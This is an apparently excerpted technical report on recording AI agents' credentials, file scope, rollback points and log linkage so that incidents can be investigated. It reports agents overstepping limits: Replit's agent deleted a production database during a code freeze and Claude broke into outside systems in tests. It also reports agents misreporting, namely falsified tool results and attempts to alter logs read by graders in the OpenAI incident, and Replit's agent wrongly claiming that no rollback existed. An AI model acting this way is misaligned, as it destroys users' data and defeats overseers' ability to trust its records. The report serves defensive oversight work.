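A third log, from the authorization server that issues permissions, can show whether the agent had authority for an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the authorization server logged an employee's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the recipient and attachment that the employee had approved. For another, the employee had clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server had no matching approval. That email would have looked authorized in the agent's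 own log. This finding depends on the authorization server's log being complete, because an approval could also be missing if the server had lost its entries for that hour.

A shared credential does not identify who used it, so it cannot reliably link entries in different logs. In Zhao's example, the gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the available records were not enough to tell which. Investigators had a similar problem with the shared credential for OpenAI's package service. Revoking a shared token would also stop every run that uses it.

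### The IETF draft and NIST's work

The IETF draft is not yet a standard. The July 2026 revision, by Kasselman and colleagues from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to combine existing protocols to identify agents and control their access, without proposing a new one. When the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, discussed the draft that month, several people supported it, but one objected that it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads (programs that run as services).

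That objection matters for agents on laptops, because the draft treats every agent as a workload with its own identifier, and an agent that uses a developer's login may have no separate identity.

The working group has since adopted the draft. The status page for the version by Kasselman and colleagues, last updated on 9 September, lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. Zhao, who quotes the new version, finds that its minimum audit fields still include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The new version also leaves each operator to write its own access policy. The text may change, since Internet-Drafts are works in progress, and a draft expires after six months unless it is updated.

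The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should last for one task or remain fixed, and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a session on the results.

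By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments but was still requesting feedback. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description as a later step. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper used "AI". An operator who needs a credential record today therefore has to choose the fields without a finished standard from either organisation.

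### How narrow should tokens be?

With a separate token for each run and service, investigators have a narrow scope and a short period of exposure to examine, and they can trace the token's identifier to a single run. The records take little storage. If a company starts 10,000 runs a day and each uses five services, it needs 50,000 tokens a day, and at 500 bytes per token, the records take up 25 megabytes.

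Delegated credentials take more work to administer. Somebody has to decide which permissions each kind of task needs, and too narrow a scope will make the agent fail halfway through. Every run also depends on the authorization server, so an outage there can stop all the agents. Some older services accept only fixed keys, which the operator has to keep outside the sandbox or replace by hand.

Registering each agent with each service would be impractical at this scale. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from an Anthropic employee, proposes that a platform hosting many agents have a separate issuer for each customer, to sign statements about that customer's agents. An authorization server establishes trust in the issuer once, and each agent still has its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns. In the example above, this could reduce 50,000 registrations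 a day to five initial ones for each customer.

A person who has to approve every token may soon stop reading the requests. Zhao suggests letting a person approve a defined batch, such as several named documents for one recipient. Investigators can still check the agent's actions against the approved batch.

One token per run and service is probably a reasonable default for private data and for any service where the agent can make changes. Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which cover one transaction and stop working if someone changes its details. These could be worth the extra work for payments. A shared credential may be acceptable for downloading public packages, but the operator should first test whether it permits anything else, as OpenAI's "reader" credential did.

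## Recording the files in reach and the rollback points

A file can contain a key, customer data or a script that another program will run later. Investigators therefore need a record of which files the agent's code could read or change, and which rollback points were available to undo its changes.

### File scope

An agent's file scope is the set of locations its code can open, with the rights to read, write and execute at each one. In a container or virtual machine, the scope is the image's files plus any mounts, which are folders attached from elsewhere, usually the host. In an operating-system sandbox, the code works in the host's file system, and the scope is a list of rules for paths.

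*Aegis OS* (2026), a paper on a runtime for coding agents, describes one such arrangement. The agent can read and write in the project folder, can't write to the `.git` folder inside it, and can't open three folders that usually hold keys. An invented record could look like this:

```
run 355  file scope 9e04...7ab1
/home/dana/shop         read, write, execute
/home/dana/shop/.git    read
/home/dana/.ssh         none
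/home/dana/.aws         none
/home/dana/.gnupg       none
all other paths         read, execute
```

The last line covers far more files than the rest of the list. Without it, an investigator might not realise that the agent could read all of Dana's documents. The `.git` folder has its own line because Git can run scripts stored there. If the agent could change those scripts, its code might later run outside the sandbox with Dana's rights. Python can run a script it only has permission to read, so withholding the execute right restricts the agent less than it appears to.

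The record has to cover more than the project folder. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. In 77 of the 290 reports, the harness's restrictions applied to its built-in file tools but not to shell commands. If file tools and shell commands have different access rights, the record needs separate entries for them.

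### What the list can hide

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. Inside a container, the link leads to whatever the container has at that path, so it usually can't reach the host's files. But if a harness tool runs on the host and follows the same link, it may open a file that the container could not. A hard link is a second name for the same file. The package manager pnpm uses hard links to place shared files in a project, so changing one of those files can also affect other projects. The operator can list existing links before the run, but the agent may create new ones, so the component that enforces the rules should log both the path the program requested and the final path it opened.

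Configuration files whose names begin with a dot don't appear in ordinary folder listings. Some contain passwords, and others control programs outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found cases where agents with write access to a project overwrote credential files or changed the code editor's security settings.

Inherited environment variables can hold secrets that no file rule covers. A program can also inherit an open file and keep using it even if the scope blocks that file's path. Control sockets, such as Docker's, are easy to miss because a socket in a mounted folder looks like an ordinary file in the list.

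### File access logs

A scope record shows which files the agent could have opened, while a file access log shows which files its code opened or changed. The scope record takes a few kilobytes at most, and the operator can store it once under its hash. The access log grows as the agent works. If a build opens 60,000 files and each entry takes 150 bytes, that build adds 9 megabytes to the log.

The transcript is a poor substitute for an access log, because the text of a command rarely shows which files it changed. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of an agent working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls, but only about 5% of those commands contained the symbols that redirect output, for example into a file.

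Crab, a system that saves and restores sandboxes, monitors system calls from the host to detect changes. In a test on 2,063 hand-labelled turns, it detected every turn that changed files and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. The check took a median of 31 to 72 milliseconds per turn, mostly while the agent was waiting for the model. But Crab looks for changes that remain at the end of a turn, because those are what it needs to save. An investigator would also want to know about temporary files and file reads.

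Zhong and colleagues built a file system for agents, YoloFS, that logs each changed path with a reference to its previous version. It also logs every access that a rule blocked or that required the user's approval. Reads that a rule already permitted leave no entry. Reading and writing a large file with YoloFS was at most 2% slower than on an ordinary Linux file system.

A complete log of reads can save an operator a lot of work, because if a file containing a key was in scope but has no entry in the log, the key probably stayed private. A reasonable compromise is to log every change and every attempt to open a file with secrets or personal data, but skip ordinary reads of source code and libraries. The operator still needs the scope record, because the log may have lost entries and the operator may not have known which files were sensitive.

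### What each kind of rollback point covers

| Rollback point | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control commit | Tracked files in one repository | Ignored files, files elsewhere, running programs |
| Harness checkpoint | Usually files changed with the harness's editing tools | Often changes made by shell commands |
| File system snapshot | All files in the chosen volume or folder | Other volumes, running programs |
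| Database backup | The data at one moment or over a period | Code, other files, other databases |
| Whole-machine snapshot | The disk, the memory or both | Outside services and, often, mounted host folders |

Commits take little time or storage, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent may be able to delete. Commits also leave out files that developers tell Git to ignore, which are often large or sensitive.

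Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. According to Anthropic, these checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands and usually don't capture edits by subagents. A restore also skips symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Checkpoints in Kiro CLI, a coding agent from AWS, disappear when the session ends.

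File system snapshots can be very fast because of copy-on-write, in which two versions share all their data until one of them changes. *Aegis OS* reports that creating a working copy of a 1,000-file project this way took 6 milliseconds, while copying each file took 113 milliseconds. But restoring a whole volume also discards any changes other people have made there since the snapshot.

Some databases keep a continuous history of changes. Neon, which supplies databases for apps on the coding platform Replit, typically keeps up to seven days of history and can restore a database to any moment in that period. Restoring the database does not change the code, so the code may no longer match the data.

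A "whole-machine snapshot" may not save the whole machine. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists Firecracker's snapshots as saving a machine's running programs but not its file system. Crabbox, a tool for running code on cloud machines, can save the full main disk, including credentials and logs. According to Crabbox, users can't delete its Cloudflare container snapshots, which expire 30 days after their creation or last restore, so the operator should replace any key they may contain.

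### How much the coverage matters

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of leaving something out of a restore. For each of three agents, they chose 100 tasks that the agent could solve and recorded it solving them. They then replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point in each task and counted how many tasks still ended correctly.

| What the restore brought back | Claude Code, terminal tasks | iFlow CLI, terminal tasks | SWE-agent, code repair |
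|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Everything Crab saves, including running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files was enough for code repair, where the final files determine success, but the terminal tasks often depended on programs running in the background.

With Crab, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash. Saving the full state after every turn was equally reliable, but with 96 sandboxes on one machine, tasks took up to 3.8 times as long. Crab avoids most of this delay by skipping the save after the 70 to 87% of turns that changed nothing it needed to keep. The test covered only accidental crashes, so it doesn't show how well a restore works after someone tampers with the sandbox.

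Dong and colleagues built their sandbox, DeltaBox, for speed, so it saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. A save took 10.83 milliseconds and a restore 1.86, compared with 1,072 and 425 milliseconds for the sandbox software E2B on the same kind of task. DeltaBox restores files and memory together, because otherwise a running program may rely on file contents that no longer exist. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a slower design, with a reported overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

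Agents can also use rollback points to correct their own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 routine tasks in which a command secretly deleted or overwrote files. YoloFS showed the agent a list of file changes after each command, and in 8 tasks the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but YoloFS held them back for the user's review. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so damage would probably be harder to spot in a real project.

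### What to log for each rollback point

An invented entry for a snapshot taken just before the package install in run 318 could look like this:

```
{"id":"rp-318-07","time":"14:07:50","type":"file system snapshot",
 "covers":["/work"],"omits":["/cache","memory","ticket system"],
 "last_call":41,"creator":"host snapshot service",
 "can_delete":["backup administrators"],"expires":"2027-01-04",
 "restore_tested":"2026-11-30, passed"}
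```

The identifier recorded for a rollback point has to be one that the restore tool accepts. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, for example, it is the identifier of the user message that started the turn.

A snapshot's timestamp alone doesn't show which actions the snapshot includes, because a command may still have been running when it was taken. The entry should also name the last completed tool call and any call still in progress. This is especially important when checkpoints are far apart. One prompt to Claude Code can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and an example in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect saves a checkpoint only every three turns.

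Recording who created a rollback point and which accounts can delete it helps an investigator judge whether the agent could have removed or replaced it. It's also useful to record who can restore it. Replit, for instance, limits database restores to people who can already edit the data.

A restore test should run on a separate machine so that it doesn't overwrite current work, and it should compare the restored data with known file hashes or database query results. The log entry needs the date of the test because a later change to the setup could break the restore procedure.

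A working rollback point can still be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) includes an example of a document with an approved version at checkpoint A and a later edit at checkpoint B that failed a check. Software that always restores the newest version would choose B, and if the agent then repaired the document, the final result would hide the mistake. After a security incident, the newest snapshot may contain the attacker's changes, so the log should also include the results of any checks on the saved state.

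### What a restore can and cannot undo

| Effect | How to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Changed file or installed package | Restore a rollback point that covers it |
| New cloud server | Ask the cloud provider to shut it down |
| Changed rows in an outside database | Write back the old values, if somebody kept them |
| Payment | Request a refund |
| Sent email | Send a correction, although the recipient may already have acted |
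| Disclosed key or personal data | Impossible, although revoking the key limits further use |

Corrective actions are easier if software prepares them in advance. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the sandbox from a snapshot and reverses changes in outside services through separate requests. When an agent changes a database, for example, Planarian saves the old values in the same transaction. This added 1 to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks. It works only for operations that Planarian supports and that the service allows it to reverse.

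A restore can also cause new effects outside the sandbox. If an agent returns to a state from before a payment, it may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible tool call with its arguments and the branch of the run it belongs to. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with this log. If the agent repeats a payment, it receives the old response and no money moves. If the amount or recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. The comparison could be wrong, so the payment service also needs to guard against repeated payments.

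Irreversible harm seems common in reported cases. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent harm, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so permanent harm may make up a smaller share of all agent mistakes.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and it had destroyed all versions of the database. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual.

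Replit's documentation correctly said at the time that a rollback included "any database changes", according to The Stack. But Lemkin initially repeated the agent's claim that the deletion could not be reversed, and Analytics India Magazine reported it as fact. An agent's statement about recovery is only a prediction by a language model. A log entry showing what the rollback point covered and that a test restore had succeeded would have been much better evidence.

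Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback system. The rules for what a rollback restores have since changed, which is another reason to record what each rollback point covers. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now explains that a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects it, and that production databases must be restored separately. Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of production history, depending on the customer's plan. But it still calls a checkpoint a "complete snapshot" of the app, which could lead users to expect a rollback to recover production data.

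### Saving evidence before a restore

Restoring a machine in place can erase the files an intruder left, the programs still running and any logs stored on it. Zhong and colleagues point out that a rollback in ZFS discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS instead adds the rollback to its history and keeps the abandoned changes. With most other systems, the operator has to save the evidence first:

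1. Pause the agent's machine and cut off its network access. Shutting it down would erase its memory, and leaving it running would let the agent add to the damage. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that agents can make a first mistake worse by acting on it.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, because copies may still work elsewhere.
3. Save the machine's disk and memory in their current state. Copy the transcript and the proxy, file and service logs to storage that the agent can't reach, and record a hash of each copy.
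4. Suspend the automatic deletion of older logs and rollback points.
5. Find the earliest suspicious tool call and choose a rollback point from before it.
6. Restore to a new machine, check the result and fix the boundary that failed before any agent uses it.
7. Reverse the remaining effects in outside services, after exporting their audit logs.

If an outside service is still losing data, the operator should revoke the credentials first. The copy from step 3 may contain live keys and personal data, so it needs the same access restrictions as the original machine. The operator should leave the original disk untouched until the investigation ends, because the first rollback point chosen may be too late.

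## Linking boundary records to a single tool call

The harness, the proxy, the authorization server and the program that starts the sandbox usually write separate logs, each with its own identifiers and clock. To work out what one tool call could reach, an investigator has to find the entries in each log that applied to that call.

Linking a boundary record to a tool call is hard even for the package install in run 318. The harness logs the install as call 42, while the proxy logs a connection from process 2187 without the call number. The investigator can't reliably match the two by time, because agents can run calls in parallel, the programs they start can keep running after a call returns, and the clocks may disagree.

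Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Missing links also make an attack harder to understand. In the hypothetical key theft that Chen and colleagues describe, nothing in the log connected reading the key to the request that sent it out.

### Three ways to record the boundary

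The simplest design copies the whole boundary record into every tool-call event. An investigator can then understand any event even if every other record is lost. But if the boundary record takes up 4 kilobytes and a run has 10,000 calls, the copies take up 40 megabytes. Repeated text compresses well, so the files on disk may be much smaller, but the logging software still has to send and index the full amount.

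OpenTelemetry's developers had a similar problem with conversations. According to Greptime (2026), they stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that searching and matching them was hard.

A second design writes the boundary once per run. This takes only 4 kilobytes, but the record becomes wrong as soon as anything changes.

A versioned design avoids both problems. The software records the boundary at the start and at every change, and the record of each call includes the hash of the version that applied, as with sandbox profiles. In binary form, 10,000 hashes of 32 bytes each take 320 kilobytes, and each stored copy of the boundary adds 4 kilobytes. The table assumes that the boundary changes five times during the run, which requires six copies.

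| Design | Storage for 10,000 calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy in every event | 40 MB | Expensive to send and index |
| One record per run | 4 KB | Wrong after the first change |
| Record at the start and at each change, cited by every call | 344 KB | Losing one record affects every call that cites it |

The versioned design is the best default for most agents. To limit the damage from a lost record, the software can repeat the full record every 500 calls, which adds 80 kilobytes. A copy with the same hash from another run can also replace the lost record.

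A version record can also consist of references, with hashes for the sandbox profile, network rules and file scope, and identifiers for the credentials. Each call then needs only one hash to cover the whole boundary. Short-lived credentials create many versions, but each version is small. An agent that receives a new token every five minutes for eight hours creates 96 versions, which take up 48 kilobytes at 500 bytes each.

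The software should store each new boundary version before any call cites it, because a crash could otherwise leave calls citing a version that is missing. Zhu and colleagues' OpenPort gateway has a similar rule. An agent's request to change data first becomes a draft, and every record of an executed change must refer to exactly one stored draft. An operator can regularly check that every cited boundary version exists. If one is missing, the investigator should treat the boundary as unknown for the calls that cite it.

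### When the boundary changes during a run

This invented log continues the example of run 318:

```
14:02:08  boundary v1  sandbox 4be1...c07d, network c52e...90ab
14:07:55  call 42      v1
14:09:30  boundary v2  no sandbox, host network, rule 7
14:09:31  call 43      v2
14:11:02  call 44      v1
14:20:15  boundary v3  sandbox 4be1...c07d, network d7a3...04be
14:24:40  call 51      v3
```

Call 43 ran outside the sandbox under an exception. At 14:20, a developer approved access to another server, which created version 3.

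If the log contained only the boundary at the start of the run, an investigator would wrongly conclude that call 43 could not open the host's files and that call 51 could not connect to the new server. A logged connection to that server might look like an escape from the sandbox. If the proxy had lost the entry for that connection, the investigator would have no reason to check the server. A record written only at the end of the run would make it look as if call 42 already had access to the server.

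Call 44 went back to version 1 even though version 2 was newer, so the program that starts each call should log which version it applied. That version should list the network rules the proxy has loaded, since an edited rule can take minutes to reach the proxy.

### Identifiers that join the logs

| Identifier | What it connects | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run | All the entries from one run | Agents that share a proxy are hard to tell apart |
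| Tool call | A call with its processes and connections | The investigator has to match entries by time |
| Agent and parent agent | A helper agent with the agent that started it | The helper's calls look like a separate task |
| Policy revision | A decision with the rules behind it | The investigator may read a later version of the rules |
| Trace context | Requests that pass through several services | The trail ends at the first service |

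Trace context comes from performance monitoring. A trace follows one request through several services. It consists of spans, each recording one operation and its start and end times. When one service calls another, it passes on the trace's identifier and its own span's identifier, usually in a request header. The receiving service includes both in its records. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, OpenTelemetry also defines how to pass this context through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

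Spans can also link a security decision to the call it concerned. Microsoft recommends making the span for a security check a child of the operation it protects, such as a tool call, and one operation can have several checks. The same arrangement would work for egress decisions.

*0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project Kube Agentic Networking, recommends logging an explicit entry when access fails because no rule allowed it. The entry is named "default-deny" and has a field marking the rule as implicit, to distinguish it from any rule an operator has given the same name. The proposal also gives retries the same trace identifier, because an agent often changes the arguments or the tool when it tries again. This would let an investigator link a refused call to a later successful attempt at the same thing.

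Trace context is not always reliable evidence of which tool call produced a record. A package manager may not pass it on, a proxy can't read it in traffic it doesn't decrypt, and code in the sandbox can change it. As with package mirrors, a component outside the sandbox should therefore add the run and call identifiers and overwrite any that the agent's code supplied. The run identifier is still needed because a harness may start a new trace for each user request.

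### Clocks and overlapping activity

Even with shared identifiers, an investigator needs accurate times to put events in order. A test connection can reveal the difference between two clocks. Suppose the harness sends a request at 09:00:07.10 and receives the proxy's reply at 09:00:07.30, while the proxy logs the request at 09:00:09.70. The proxy must have handled the request between the two times on the harness's clock, so its own clock is between 2.40 and 2.60 seconds ahead. An investigator who doesn't correct for this difference could match a connection to the wrong call if the calls are short. The operator should repeat the test during long runs because clocks drift. Each component should also number its entries, so that their order is preserved if someone resets the clock.

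If three calls run in the same sandbox at once, a connection could have come from any of them. On Linux, the program that starts each call can put it in its own control group, a kernel feature for managing sets of processes. Any process the call starts joins the same group automatically. A recorder on the host can then look up which group made a connection. If this isn't possible, the log should list all three calls as candidates.

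**Background processes.** At 14:31, the package mirror in run 318 sent 48 kilobytes to an unknown address on behalf of a Python program. Suppose the agent was searching a text file at that moment, in call 58. Matching by time would link the upload to this harmless search, but the program's control group could show that it came from the install in call 42. A process number alone is not enough, because the operating system reuses them.

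The program's boundary had also changed since the install. A process normally keeps the sandbox restrictions it started with, but the proxy applies its current rules to new connections. The program could therefore use the access that the developer approved at 14:20, 12 minutes after the install began. To find out what call 42 could reach, an investigator has to check every version of the network rules that was in force between the start of the call and the end of the last process it started.

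If a tool call schedules a job or has another service start a program, the new process may belong to a different control group from the call's other processes. The log should link that process to the call that created it.

Each child agent needs its own identifier, along with the identifiers of its parent and of the call that started it. An investigator can then follow the chain back to the original request, even if an agent in between shortened or dropped the instructions, which Surapani and colleagues identify as a common problem. They also recommend logging the delegation chain as it stood at each call, because the final token may not show it.

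### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry's list of generative AI fields includes identifiers for agents, conversations and tool calls, which can help to join the logs. It has no fields for the sandbox, the network policy, the scope of a credential or a parent agent.

The tool type field distinguishes tools that run on the agent's side from those that run on the client's. This suggests which machine ran the tool, but it doesn't show what the tool could reach there.

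OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for starting an agent, which partly makes up for the missing parent field. If the parent's and child's spans are in the same trace, their nesting shows which agent started which. The span's kind also distinguishes agents that run in the same process from those that usually run elsewhere, which can help an investigator decide whether a child shared its parent's sandbox.

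OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not stable yet. An April 2026 copy of the agent page marks the page and every generative AI field as "Development". Datadog's *Open Source Hub* reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. In August, the conventions were still marked "Development" in the new repository, according to TrueFoundry.

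Field names have already changed. Greptime reports, for example, that version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so two current products may use different names for the same information. Each event should include the version of the conventions, or a search for the new name could miss entries that use the old one.

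Operators can already use some of these identifiers. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents that Claude Code sets the conversation identifier and tool name itself. An operator could add boundary fields under a separate prefix, so their names wouldn't clash with any that OpenTelemetry later defines.

### Two published audit schemas

Chen and colleagues give a sample audit entry for a single tool call, which they describe as illustrative. Zhu and colleagues list the minimum fields for an event in an OpenPort gateway. The table compares the entry with these fields.

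| Information | Sample tool-call entry | OpenPort event |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | Identifier and timestamp | Identifier and timestamp |
| Run | Session identifier | Not listed |
| Agent | Model and platform version | Application identifier |
| Parent agent | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tool call | Tool, server and call identifier | Action and optional request identifier |
| Person | User | User and, for approvals, the approver |
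| Credential | Token's remaining lifetime and a scope check | Key identifier |
| Policy | Name, version, decision and context hash | Reason code |
| Arguments and result | Arguments, hashes and output size | Limited details without secrets |
| Sandbox | Not listed | Not listed |
| Network | Not listed | Caller's address |
| Files in reach | Only a label for output from the workspace | Not listed |
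| Rollback point | Not listed | Not listed |

Chen and colleagues' entry is better for following a single call. It records the step of the agent's plan that led to the call and how many times the plan has changed. An investigator could use this to find every call that used a particular token after a change of plan. The policy version in the example is only a number, "1.2.0", so an investigator would have to trust that nobody had edited the rules without changing the number.

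The OpenPort event doesn't include a policy version. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend saving the relevant policy settings with each draft, so that a reviewer can see what applied when the agent made the request. This works for changes to data, but reads don't create drafts, so an investigator would need another record of the policy for them. The request identifier is optional and comes from the agent's side, so it can't reliably link a gateway event to a tool call.

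OpenPort reasonably leaves out the sandbox, because the gateway runs on the application's side and can't observe it. The operator has to record the sandbox elsewhere and add a shared identifier.

There is also no established test of whether an audit schema is complete. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten agent-security benchmarks and found that none evaluated this.

### A sample event

This event for call 42 adds the missing links. It is an invented example that does not follow a published standard, and its hashes are shortened.

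```
{"type":"tool_call","sequence":1187,"run":318,"call":42,
 "agent":"main","parent_agent":null,"parent_call":null,
 "trace":"9f2c...41d0",
 "started":"14:07:55.310","returned":"14:07:59.640",
 "boundary_start":{"version":1,"hash":"e61b...7f24"},
 "boundary_return":{"version":1,"hash":"e61b...7f24"},
 "rollback":"rp-318-07","left_running":[2204],
 "recorder":"host-recorder 1.8"}
```

The boundary hash points to the version record, which refers to the sandbox profile, network rules, file scope and credentials. The version number is also needed because a run that returns to earlier settings produces the same hash again. The event includes the version both when the call starts and when it returns, because the boundary may change during a long call.

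`left_running` identifies the Python program that was still active when the install returned. When that program ends, the recorder writes another event with the time and the version then in force. If the second event is missing, the investigator must assume the program ran until the sandbox stopped. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that an event was lost.

The event leaves out the command and its output, which are already in the transcript under the same run and call numbers.

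### Why sampling must not drop boundary records

Performance monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, for example 1%. This works well for measuring speed, because a small sample of similar requests gives a good estimate of the average. But an investigator usually needs the record of one particular run. Claude broke into outside systems in seven of Anthropic's test runs. If Anthropic had kept boundary records for a random 1% of runs, it would have had only about a 7% chance of keeping at least one of those seven records.

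Some systems wait until a trace finishes and keep it if it has errors or long delays. They can miss a connection that should have been impossible, because it can succeed quickly and without an error. Other systems decide whether to keep a span as it starts. OpenTelemetry recommends supplying the operation, provider, model, and server address and port at that point to inform the decision, but none of these shows whether the agent had an unusually wide boundary.

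Surapani and colleagues discuss keeping full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This could reduce the amount logged for ordinary file reads, but it depends on recognising in advance which actions are high-risk. For example, a package install looks routine until someone discovers that the package is malicious. Even a summary of a routine call should therefore cite the call's boundary version.

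Zhu and colleagues allow counting events instead of logging each one when a request fails before the gateway can identify the application behind it, because an attacker could otherwise fill the log with invalid requests. Every authenticated request still needs its own event.

Operators can sample timing data as usual if they send boundary records and the short tool-call events through a separate channel with no sampling. That channel can still lose records if its queue fills or the network fails. To check for losses, operators can change the boundary a known number of times under heavy load and count the records that reach storage.

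## Protecting boundary records from the agent they describe

A boundary record is good evidence only if the agent could not have changed it. Some agents try to change their logs. During the OpenAI incident, many agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they expected an automated grader to read them. Operators therefore need to decide which program writes each record, where it stores the record, and how to check for changes and gaps.

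### How far to trust each writer

The table lists four possible writers, from the least to the most trustworthy.

| Writer | What it can record | What it can falsify or omit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its reasons and its own account of what happened | Anything, by mistake or on purpose |
| The harness | Tool calls, results and the settings it applied | Any entry, if it has a fault or the agent gains control of it; it usually misses what a command's programs do |
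| The component that enforces the rule, such as a proxy | Its rules and each decision | Its own entries, if someone compromises it; it misses anything that takes another route |
| An outside party, such as the receiving service | The requests that reached it | Its own entries, although the agent would have to compromise another organisation to change them; it misses everything inside the sandbox |

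This order ranks records by how hard they would be for the agent to alter, not by how much they cover. A ticket system's records are strong evidence that it received a request, but they don't show a connection that the proxy refused. The best source for a fact is usually the most trustworthy writer that could observe it.

An agent's own account can help explain why it acted, but it is weak evidence of what it could access. The agent may be wrong without meaning to deceive, as Replit's agent was about the database rollback.

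Most operators rely on the harness to keep these records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

Harness records can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. The research harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In a set of 28 runs with one model, Dai and colleagues found 19 in which SWE-agent had rejected replies for this or one other reason. The saved records did not show that anything was missing.

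A harness is more trustworthy than the agent only if the agent can't modify it. Pirch and colleagues note that personal assistants like OpenClaw can extend themselves by changing their own code. If such an assistant can also change the code that writes its log, the log is hardly better evidence than the agent's own account.

### False tool results in the OpenAI transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained tool calls that the agent had deliberately falsified. In one, the recorded command would not have produced the recorded output.

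All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. Agents also looked for ways to remove earlier entries. Some considered changing logs inside their containers, and a few tried, but those logs were not the source of the transcripts. The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully edited the transcripts afterwards.

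The true share of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators later noticed. Subtler falsifications could also have escaped the investigators, who had to leave most of the reading to AI agents because the transcripts were so long. Dai and colleagues found that models are not very good at this kind of check. They gave three models 115 agent records, each with one careful alteration, along with the originals. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers did worse than any of the models, identifying 37% of the altered records.

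Wijk and colleagues can't rule out larger or better-hidden falsifications, but they argue reasonably that these are unlikely. If agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable changes, some attempts of intermediate quality should have appeared in the transcripts, and the investigators found none.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding, but the two reports may describe different records or different kinds of change.

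Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate copy of the tool results, taken from a point that the agents had not compromised. Neither report describes such a copy. Wijk and colleagues suggest that a grader checking the agents' methods would probably have read transcripts like the ones they received.

Alternatively, the monitors may have read the same transcripts, and OpenAI may have meant that no agent changed them after the harness wrote them. The investigators also found no such edits. But at least 96 of the transcripts would have contained false results from the start, and a monitor would have read them as genuine. This interpretation also fits OpenAI's wording poorly, because manipulating "tool trajectories" would normally include falsifying results.

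The published reports don't settle the question. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published their own, and their investigation did not extend to checking its claims. OpenAI could settle the question by explaining which component writes the monitors' logs and where that component gets the tool results.

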